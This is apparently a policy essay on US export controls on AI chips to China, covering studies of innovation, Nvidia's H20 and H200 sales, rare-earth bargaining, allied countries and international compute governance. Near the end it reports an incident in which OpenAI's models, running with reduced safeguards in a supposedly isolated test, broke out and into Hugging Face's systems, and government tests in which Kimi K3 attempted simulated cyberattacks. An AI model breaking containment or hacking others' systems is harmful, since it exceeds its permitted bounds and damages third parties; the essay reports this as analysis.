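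There is good evidence for that second effect. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese companies dropped American suppliers and took on new Chinese ones after the US put them on export blacklists, with no significant change in their total number of suppliers. Investors seem to expect this. In a very preliminary paper, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that the share prices of Chinese suppliers rose when the US blacklisted their customers.

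But extra demand only produces more chips if suppliers can expand. Huawei depends on SMIC's factories and on scarce high-bandwidth memory, so in the short run a protected market may just mean higher prices and longer waits for its chips. Chip controls give Huawei more customers, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many it can serve. By this reasoning, the worst combination is strict chip controls with loose tool controls, which is roughly what China faced while SMIC was stockpiling machines.

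Beijing can also protect Chinese chipmakers itself. Triolo writes that it probably told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, after the US had decided to allow sales again. If so, Huawei would have gained some customers under a looser American policy too. A stricter rule in October 2022 would still have had a drawback. The A800 and H800 kept Chinese companies on Nvidia's hardware for another year, and without them these companies would have had to start adapting to Chinese chips sooner, though with fewer of those chips available.

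### What earlier controls did to Chinese innovation

Economists' studies of how Chinese companies responded to earlier American restrictions have conflicting results. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the study most favourable to the critics, examined a 2007 rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found nearly the opposite for companies on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist.

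Three smaller pieces of evidence also concern the Entity List: *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), the journal paper *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, and *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang). In the table, R&D means spending on research and development.

| Study | Restriction and data | Effect on R&D | Effect on patents or innovation |
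|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule; importers, 2000–2013 | Up 49.1% | Patent applications up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List; 182 listed firms identified | Not the outcome studied | Applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List; firms, 2015–2022 | No increase | Not the outcome studied |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity lists; Chinese firms | R&D intensity up 16.58% the next year | Little effect, or a negative one |
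| Yu and colleagues | Entity List; listed companies, 2010–2017 | Up in the long run | Down in the short run |

The 2007 rule allows an unusually clean test because BIS first proposed to restrict 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them. Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only products from the dropped categories. Imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the US and by 55.4% from the whole world, so the companies did not find full replacements abroad. They spent more on research and patented more, both in fields related to the lost goods and in many others.

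Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also applied for more patents in the restricted technologies. Their applications rose by 361%, but from a very low base, going from about 0.02 per company each year to about 0.09. The team had supplier records only from 2014 and assumed that the same relationships existed earlier. The growth in patenting remained when they matched companies more closely on size, growth and past research, but the growth in R&D was no longer statistically significant.

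These two groups correspond fairly well to the two sides of the AI chip dispute. The importers resemble DeepSeek, which had to manage without an input it lost, and the suppliers resemble Huawei. This is the best statistical support for the critics that I would expect from a case that predates controls on AI chips.

The importers became more innovative, but losing the goods still hurt their business. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

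Cao and colleagues matched blacklisted companies with similar ones that the US had not blacklisted. The fall in patenting came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners did not patent less, and some results suggest that they patented more. That may explain why the two studies disagree, since the 2007 rule mainly took away goods, whereas blacklisting also broke up research partnerships. The October 2022 rule limited American help as well as goods, so it could be having both effects on China's chip industry.

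None of these studies covers AI chips under the current rules. Patent applications are also weak evidence that a factory can make millions of working chips, which is the main difficulty for Huawei and SMIC. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patenting led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

### Whether lost sales reduced American research

Chip companies have to spend heavily before they sell anything, so they depend on large sales to recover their costs. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a possible "death spiral", in which lower sales lead to less research, worse products and still lower sales. China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4% of those. Losing the whole Chinese market would therefore have cost them sales worth about 17% of the world total.

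The AI chip controls cover only part of that market. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, models what would happen if the controls led to a complete break with China, so its projections are for a much more extreme case. The US-China Business Council, a trade group whose members have an obvious interest in looser rules, has said that those members already lost revenue, laid off workers and cut research because of the controls, according to The Wire China.

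Crosignani and colleagues studied 156 American companies whose Chinese customers the US blacklisted between 2010 and 2022. Adjusted for market movements, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5%, or about $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Compared with exporters to China of similar size in the same industries, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Within three years, they had not made up for the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

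These losses are substantial, but the study concerns blacklisted customers in many industries, not the limits on AI chips. *Collateral Damage* mistakenly presents the share price losses as a response to the October 2022 rule alone. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital spending, and their main results do not include research spending, so the study cannot confirm that a death spiral has begun.

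In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher used companies' calls with investors to identify which of the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks the October 2022 controls had affected. The affected companies spent 68% more on research in the two years after the rule than in the two years before, while the unaffected companies spent 27% more.

Schumacher's figures show that lost Chinese sales did not force the affected companies as a group to cut research spending in those two years. They do not show that the controls increased research. The affected companies mostly sold products for AI data centres, where demand was growing very fast, and they might have spent even more without the controls.

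The argument is weakest for Nvidia, because it could sell nearly every AI chip that TSMC made for it to someone else. It is stronger for toolmakers, which cannot easily replace Chinese factories as customers. Yet American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by only about 8% in 2023, to $5.9 billion, according to Gupta, Borges and Palazzi, perhaps because Chinese factories bought more of the older machines they could still get. The larger risk to toolmakers is that Chinese rivals take those customers permanently, and two or three years of data are not enough to rule that out.

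### Controlling only the newest technology

Brookings wants the US to outpace China through domestic investment and light regulation, though the US could do both while keeping the controls. Thornton prefers international agreements that set limits on the competition. Triolo would keep export controls but narrow them considerably.

Triolo objects that officials never worked out what counts as "advanced". In 2022 they set the threshold for processors at 14 to 16 nanometres, although the leading factories were already making chips at 7 and 5. He suggests moving it to 3 or 2 nanometres. Among AI chips, he would restrict only Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generations, which follow Blackwell. He would have BIS update the limits regularly with advice from a standing panel of industry experts. He would also lift all controls on memory and stop spending enforcement money on smuggled older chips, which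 he now considers to include the H200.

He thinks the current rules have large costs and no clear benefit. He says officials did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rule, and he sees no evidence that generative AI has given any military a decisive new capability. The memory controls also discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from expanding their factories in China during a worldwide shortage.

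A reply published by the Asia Society in March 2026 argues, to the contrary, that the controls are too weak rather than too broad. Chinese chipmakers cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, so selling finished Nvidia chips to China gives its laboratories hardware that domestic suppliers could not have made. These sales also free Huawei's chips for export. The article adds that older chips are still valuable, because a company that serves customers around the world needs many decent chips more than it needs the newest ones. It recommends tighter enforcement instead, with location checks on exported chips.

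Triolo's plan would keep the newest chips out of China for a while, but it would largely give up on limiting how much computing power China has. He describes the H200 as more than 18 months behind the best chips. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, a chip 18 months old is about half as fast as the newest one, and unless the rules also limited quantity, a Chinese company could make up the difference by buying twice as many. Even if it couldn't, having half as much compute would mean a delay of only about six to eight months. The plan makes sense if Triolo is right that limiting China's computing power brings no security benefit, but it makes very little sense if Amodei is right about what millions of chips could do.

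## The case for selling China second-best chips, and what the H20 and H200 sales showed

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, agreed with Triolo that the controls had handed Chinese customers to Huawei. He wanted to win them back by selling China chips a generation or more behind Nvidia's best, so that Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware and Huawei would lose customers and the income it needs for research. Parts of the Trump administration adopted the idea, and from August 2025 to October 2026 American policy came close to testing it.

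### The dependence argument

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the US should keep its best chips but sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on a call that August that Nvidia wanted "to win the support of every developer" and that American AI technology could become "the world's standard", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

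The argument relies on the difficulty of moving years of CUDA code to other hardware. A lab that can keep buying Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its code for Huawei's.

Chinese models also affect chip sales in other countries. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its August 2026 quarterly report that open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi encourage people around the world to use its products. If people mainly ran such models on rival chips, demand for Nvidia's could fall.

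Nvidia would profit from these sales. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 call. Kress also asked the government to approve Blackwell chips for China, so Nvidia wanted to sell more than its older products there.

If the argument is right, Chinese companies should buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers whenever Washington allows it. Their developers should put less work into adapting to Chinese hardware, and Huawei should sell less than it otherwise would.

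The prediction about Huawei holds only if Huawei has chips to spare. If it can already sell every chip it makes, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei, although competition might still force Huawei to lower its prices. The argument also depends on Beijing letting companies buy what they like.

### How the H20 and H200 compare with Chinese chips

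The H20 and the H200 are both Hopper chips, but the H200 is so much more powerful that selling it is a much bigger concession. The table compares them with Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's B300. The figures are the manufacturers' own or calculated from them, and those for the Ascend chips come from a roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
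|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Ascend 950DT, planned for late 2026 | about 8,000 | 4.0 | 144 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 141 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 8.0 | 288 |

The 910C has more than five times the H20's processing power, so a Chinese company had little reason, on specifications alone, to choose the H20 for training a model. But the H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth and runs CUDA, which made it attractive for inference.

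The H200 has about 23% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The gap in practice is probably wider, since the 910C is rated at about 81% of the H100's processing power but reportedly reached only about 60% of the H100's inference performance when DeepSeek tried it.

The H200 is also better for training than the H800 that DeepSeek used for V3. It has the same processing power, but its links to other chips are more than twice as fast and its memory is about 43% faster. With H200s, DeepSeek's engineers would not have needed many of the workarounds that took up part of each H800's processing power.

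Critics called the H200 a large concession because it has 6.7 times the H20's processing power. By Huawei's own roadmap, its first chip to match the H200 on that measure, the Ascend 960, would not arrive until the end of 2027. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but it then needs more chips, memory and electricity.

Supporters of the sales could reply that the H200 was already a generation old when the administration approved it. By October 2026 Nvidia was shipping its Vera Rubin systems, which put the H200 two generations behind. The H200 is well behind what American companies can buy but well ahead of what Chinese companies can make. That lead over Chinese chips is its main attraction for the dependence argument, because Chinese companies will not come to depend on a chip that is worse than a local one.

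### The H20 from April to November 2025

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without needing a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. RAND and others had asked for this limit on memory, though the government imposed it through a notice to Nvidia instead of a published rule.

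The change led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and parts it could no longer use. Its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*.

In July the administration said it would allow sales again, and Nvidia began to receive licences in August. Officials expected Nvidia to hand over 15% of the revenue, but by late August the government had not published a rule requiring this, according to VectorShift. Kress told investors that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased.

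Nvidia sold about $50 million of the chips, so a 15% share would have been $7.5 million. Nvidia wrote in its August 2026 report that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. That is stronger evidence than Triolo's guess that it had, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

Beijing discouraged purchases in several ways, according to the same report. It encouraged companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. After members of Congress proposed mandatory features in Nvidia's chips, it publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. A government agency endorsed new efficiency standards for data centres, which Nvidia fears could rule out some of its products. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker chips, as American law required.

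Lutnick may have weakened the plan to make China dependent on American chips by explaining it on television. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that this was one reason officials turned against the H20.

Beijing's pressure may not explain the whole shortfall. Nvidia also blamed an increasingly competitive Chinese market, according to VectorShift. Companies could have wanted fewer H20s because the 910C was now available, or because they had already stocked up.

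### The H200 from approval to $2.4 billion

On 8 December 2025, some weeks after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20, which the administration had restricted eight months earlier because of its memory bandwidth.

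The government collected its share through a 25% import tariff. Each H200 made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for inspection before it went to China, and it incurred the tariff when it entered the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why officials chose a tariff on imports. Nvidia could not pass any of the cost on to its customers, so the tariff did not raise the price for Chinese buyers or discourage them from buying.

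BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 and granted the first licences in February, for small amounts and specific customers. Beijing again restricted the sales. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for H200s it did not expect to sell.

The table shows how slowly sales began. It combines Nvidia's financial reports with TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), which dates the first H200 shipments to the quarter that ended on 26 July.

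| Period | US policy | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence; none granted | No H20s |
| August to October 2025 | H20 licences from August | About $50 million of H20s |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | H200 approved in December; licences from February | No H200s |
| May to July 2026 | More Chinese buyers licensed | H200s worth less than $0.9 billion |
| August to October 2026 | Licences continue | $2.4 billion of Hopper products |

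The July figure is an upper limit, and actual sales may have been far lower, because Nvidia said only that the shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026) reported the next day, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that the licences had given more Chinese buyers access to the chips.

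Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, although Nvidia's forecast for the quarter had included no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres. Neither Nvidia nor either government has explained the increase. Beijing must at least have let more chips in, perhaps because Chinese laboratories needed them more urgently.

Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. If the $2.4 billion was all for H200s at $20,000 to $30,000 each, it would have paid for 80,000 to 120,000 of them, or 40 to 60 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. They would have as much processing power as 530,000 to 800,000 H20s. China got roughly a million H20s in all of 2024, so in one quarter it would have bought more than half as much processing power as those chips provided. These estimates are too high if some of the money paid for H20s or networking equipment.

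China's licensed purchases made up 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion according to Nvidia's results. Customers elsewhere bought mostly newer chips. The H200 sales could noticeably help a few Chinese laboratories, but at that rate they left China with far less compute than the United States.

### Why the shipments stopped

In November 2026, Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that Nvidia's forecast included none.

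She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia still had the US government's approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The Commerce Department had issued the rule on rented chips the day before. Nvidia's board had also just created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, while investigators looked into the company's compliance. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, described the new management as clearly more cautious about China.

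Caution at Nvidia seems the most likely explanation for the halt, given the timing, but Beijing could also have tightened its limits again, or buyers could have received everything they had ordered. Because the reason is unknown, the halt does not show that Chinese demand had disappeared, especially as demand had apparently reached its highest level under the licences in the quarter before.

### How each side reads the episode

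Nvidia thinks the trial came too late and offered too little. It told investors in August 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and that its absence had helped competitors attract more developers and customers. It also said that no product could be competitive in China and still satisfy both governments. Zafar reports in *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* that Huang told CNBC Nvidia had conceded the market to Huawei and other local companies, which were doing well as a result.

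The best evidence for selling China second-best chips comes from 2024, when Chinese companies bought about a million H20s and Beijing did not stop them. Steady sales might have kept more developers on Nvidia's CUDA. But that same year, Huawei was collecting dies from TSMC through shell companies and stockpiling memory. Nvidia's sales may have reduced Huawei's revenue, but they did not stop it from preparing to replace Nvidia.

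Supporters of strict controls see the same record as proof that Beijing will never allow the dependence that Huang and Lutnick hoped for. If Beijing can limit how many Nvidia chips enter the country, it can let in just enough to cover what Huawei cannot supply. Chinese laboratories then get the computing power they need while Huawei keeps its customers, so the US gives up part of its advantage in compute and creates almost no dependence on its chips.

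This seems to me the most serious problem for the dependence argument, and the record mostly fits it. Beijing restricted the H20, which was much weaker for training than Huawei's chip, and eventually admitted a substantial number of H200s, which were better than anything Huawei made. But nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether Beijing planned this. It also restricted the H200 for months, even though Chinese laboratories could presumably have used more chips.

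Critics who think the controls backfire can point out that Beijing allowed large purchases of the H20 until Washington cut them off in April 2025, and discouraged them only afterwards. Dependence gives the US leverage only because the US can threaten to stop supplies, and carrying out the threat leads customers to look for other suppliers. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". It argues that relaxing the rules for the H200 while Congress pushed to tighten them produced "the worst of both worlds", because allies and suppliers could not plan.

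The April stop probably made Beijing less willing to rely on Nvidia, but in the same few months Huawei's chips improved, Lutnick made his remarks, and members of Congress proposed the features that prompted Beijing's questions about security. Beijing also continued to restrict purchases and direct companies to Chinese suppliers for about a year after Washington began to grant licences again. If American bans were the only reason for China's push for self-sufficiency, lifting them should have weakened it.

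Chinese commentators expect the push for domestic chips to continue whatever Washington does. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Xiang Ligang, head of a Beijing technology institute, as saying that China should keep developing its own chips. He added that Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if the US later eased its controls, because more developers will have adapted their software to Chinese chips. In September 2026 Huawei moved CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, to open-source development by outside programmers, which should make adapting easier.

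China's commerce ministry nevertheless objected strongly to the American rule of November 2026. Beijing seems to want its companies to be able to buy American chips without relying on them. That is sensible if it expects Washington to change its mind, and American policy on the H20 and H200 gave it good reason to expect that.

The sales therefore give little support to the idea that Washington can keep China dependent just by offering older chips. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if the US had never restricted the A100 and H100, because both governments had changed their behaviour by 2025. A formal ban on the H200 now would have a modest cost. American companies would lose about $10 billion a year at the rate of Nvidia's last quarter of sales, and almost nothing while Nvidia's shipments remain stopped.

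## The case for using the controls in negotiation, and their effect on cooperation over AI risk

A ban on the H200 would cost American companies fairly little, but it would take away something the United States could offer China in negotiations. China can withhold minerals that American factories need, and parts of the Trump administration would rather trade access to chips than lose those supplies. Others judge the controls mainly by whether they help or hinder the two governments in dealing with dangerous AI.

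### Chips for rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in car motors, disk drives and guided missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. New refineries take years to build, so a factory that loses its Chinese supplier may have to stop work within weeks. China has restricted other minerals too.

| Date | American or allied step just before | China's restriction | What followed |
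|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Netherlands restricted chipmaking machines | Licences for gallium and germanium | Exports stopped in August, then resumed |
| December 2024 | BIS limited high-bandwidth memory | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| April 2025 | Trump announced worldwide tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier; Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week |
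| October 2025 | BIS extended its blacklists to companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more | Licences even for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Each side suspended its measure for a year |

China's restrictions that stopped car production were a response to tariffs. Those that followed the chip controls of 2023 and 2024 did much less harm. China's October 2025 restrictions are the best evidence that an export control alone can provoke a severe reaction, though the American rule that prompted them covered blacklisted companies in every industry.

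Chip access became part of US trade negotiations with China in 2025. When the administration agreed in July to license the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal that covered magnets. The US had restricted the H20 only three months earlier, so its concession was to restore access it had just removed. A new control used this way is valuable even if officials never intend to keep it, but bargaining with it makes it harder to persuade anyone that the control protects national security.

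Fear of losing rare earths also seems to have delayed further restrictions. *US imposes new chip sanctions aimed at China* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, a far-left outlet hostile to both camps in Washington, gives this fear as the reason Trump and Lutnick long resisted them. When the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips in November 2026, officials prepared for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

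A basic problem with trading chips for minerals is that the US cannot take back chips it has sold. If Washington allows H200 sales for a year in return for magnets, the chips will still be running in China several years later, but China can stop supplying magnets the next month. The US would do better to offer something it can also withdraw quickly, such as rented chips, since, as Amodei noted, it can cut off access to them at once. But the November rule restricts rented access, while licences let China buy chips outright.

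China also has to want what the US is offering. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That seems inconsistent with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter that had just ended. But Beijing restricted both the H20 and the H200 for months after Washington allowed them, so it apparently doesn't value them enough to give up much in return.

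### Chatham House's objection

Chatham House argued in April 2026 that chip controls make a poor bargaining tool because chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It gives three reasons:

- Demand for AI is so strong that smugglers will keep finding ways around the rules.
- Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and cheaper inference, which need less hardware.
- Countries also compete over how quickly their businesses adopt AI, and small models are often good enough for that.

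DeepSeek's history gives some support to the first two reasons, although efficiency gains also help companies with many chips. The third is a good reason not to expect chip controls to hold back China's economy as a whole, but it is a weaker argument against Amodei, who is worried about the most capable systems.

Even if all three are right, it doesn't follow that the US should refuse to bargain with chips. If American chips are losing their value as leverage, the US has a reason to trade them soon, while China still wants them. Chatham House's better argument is that allies cannot plan around Washington's reversals. Bargaining would mean more reversals.

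Chatham House would add other layers of control, including limits on the compute used to train powerful models, checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask those systems to do. Evading all of these would be harder than evading one. But checks on users and their requests work only for models that stay on their developers' servers, and many of China's best models are free to download.

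### The cost to South-East Asia

The November 2026 rule put new licence requirements on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies' data centres there. South-East Asia had attracted investment partly by staying neutral and doing business with both the United States and China (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*). The rule makes that harder, because a data centre with Chinese customers may no longer be able to get the chips it needs.

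Malaysia has the most to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, about US$30 billion. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become "more selective", and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the region's planned capacity might never be built, but this is one anonymous person's guess, made within days of the rule. He also said operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, so some of this capacity may have been speculative anyway.

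The Malaysian government has been cooperative but wary. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply with US chip rules, but said he had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and "we cannot simply accuse", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not let them keep out investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was describing a condition on chips that American companies make in Malaysia. The November rule covers chips that enter the country, so it is unclear how much of it he was accepting.

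Singapore worried about its reputation. Its government said it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies were using chips, but said it was not Singapore's job to enforce other countries' export controls. By 1 December, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was praising Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Indonesia said it was drafting a framework to allow legitimate trade and prevent diversion.

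None of these three governments refused to cooperate, which suggests that the US can tighten the controls on rented chips without an open break with them. They need American chips and investment too much to refuse. The US was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in those nine months, at about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China. Tighter controls may still hurt the US later, if these countries look for suppliers that Washington cannot control.

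Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think countries have good reason to protect themselves against losing access to American AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a backup. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so American controls could give China more users abroad.

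### The allies the controls depend on

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan matter more to the controls than any of these countries, because ASML, Tokyo Electron and TSMC make things that American companies don't. The foreign direct product rules cover many of these products, but would be hard to enforce against an unwilling ally. If the Netherlands or Japan went back to selling China its best machines, stricter American limits on chips would matter less each year as China's own production grew.

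China's retaliation can also hurt allies, including companies that have little to do with the dispute. In September 2025, a day after BIS extended its blacklists to subsidiaries, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. The American rule was not the only cause, because the Dutch government had its own concerns about how Nexperia's owner was running the company. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers faced shortages and warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

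This makes frequent reversals in Washington damaging. An ally that gives up sales to China at America's request looks foolish if the US then permits similar sales in exchange for magnets. Someone who wants strict controls therefore has reason to oppose using them in negotiations, even if a particular deal looks good for the US.

### Whether a larger lead makes AI safer

Amodei suggested that the US could use part of a two-year lead, perhaps six months, to make its own systems safe. Halving China's compute would give the US about that much time. Bessent also linked the lead to safety, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems.

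Amodei's argument assumes that someone would use the extra time to be more careful. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and a longer lead over DeepSeek does not make it less risky for OpenAI to let Anthropic get ahead. The government could make them all slow down together, but Trump told Xi in November that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The June order to Anthropic shows that his administration will sometimes hold back a model, but the order restricted who could use finished models and did not require anyone to train the next one more slowly.

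Limiting dangerous systems to fewer developers helps only if those developers are careful. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI thought was an isolated test. They blame poor containment, which more chips for China would not have affected.

The controls have not kept advanced hacking abilities out of Chinese models either. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, released by China's Moonshot AI in July 2026, with the best American models on a simulated 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks,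 and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within two weeks.

### Whether denying China chips makes AI harder to control

The opposite view is that denying China chips speeds up the race. A government that thinks its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has reason to hurry and little reason to accept limits. Chip controls could therefore make it harder to reach the international agreements that Susan Thornton favours.

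The argument that the controls push China to race assumes that it would go more slowly if it could buy the chips it wanted. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it was already racing. The controls may have convinced its leaders that the race was more urgent, but nobody has measured how much this sped China up.

The argument about oversight is more concrete. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. He describes an international regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and let each country check that the others comply. The regime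 targets training because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

Such a regime requires governments to know where the chips are. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that a less concentrated supply chain would make new chips much harder to track. He does not attribute either problem to export controls, but the controls could worsen both because they make smuggling profitable and give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

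The controls could also make China's AI chips easier to monitor. There would be fewer chips to find, and location checks like those in the Chip Security Act are the sort of tool that Barnett's regime would need. Legal sales to China would leave records of the first buyer, but wouldn't let anyone inspect what the buyer did with the chips. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Singapore or Malaysia are easier to watch, since another company owns them and knows its customers. If the November rule pushes Chinese companies from rented chips to smuggled or domestic ones, outsiders will know less about what they train.

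*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes export controls among the tools for a worldwide pause on dangerous training. The goal is a limit on every country, not an American lead. Controls could serve that goal as a penalty if only countries that accept inspections could get chips. But China cannot get the current controls lifted by accepting inspections or limiting its own training, so they give it no incentive to do either.

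Any limit on compute would also need constant revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting point. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, so that limit would have allowed it. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, then in two years a developer could use about 6 × 10²³ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today. The limit would have to fall just as fast to keep blocking models of the same ability, and it would then cover far more data centres.

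### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and China have reached several modest agreements about AI while the controls have been in force, which suggests that the controls did not remove Beijing's reason to cooperate. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rule, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). There was no major breakthrough. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs.

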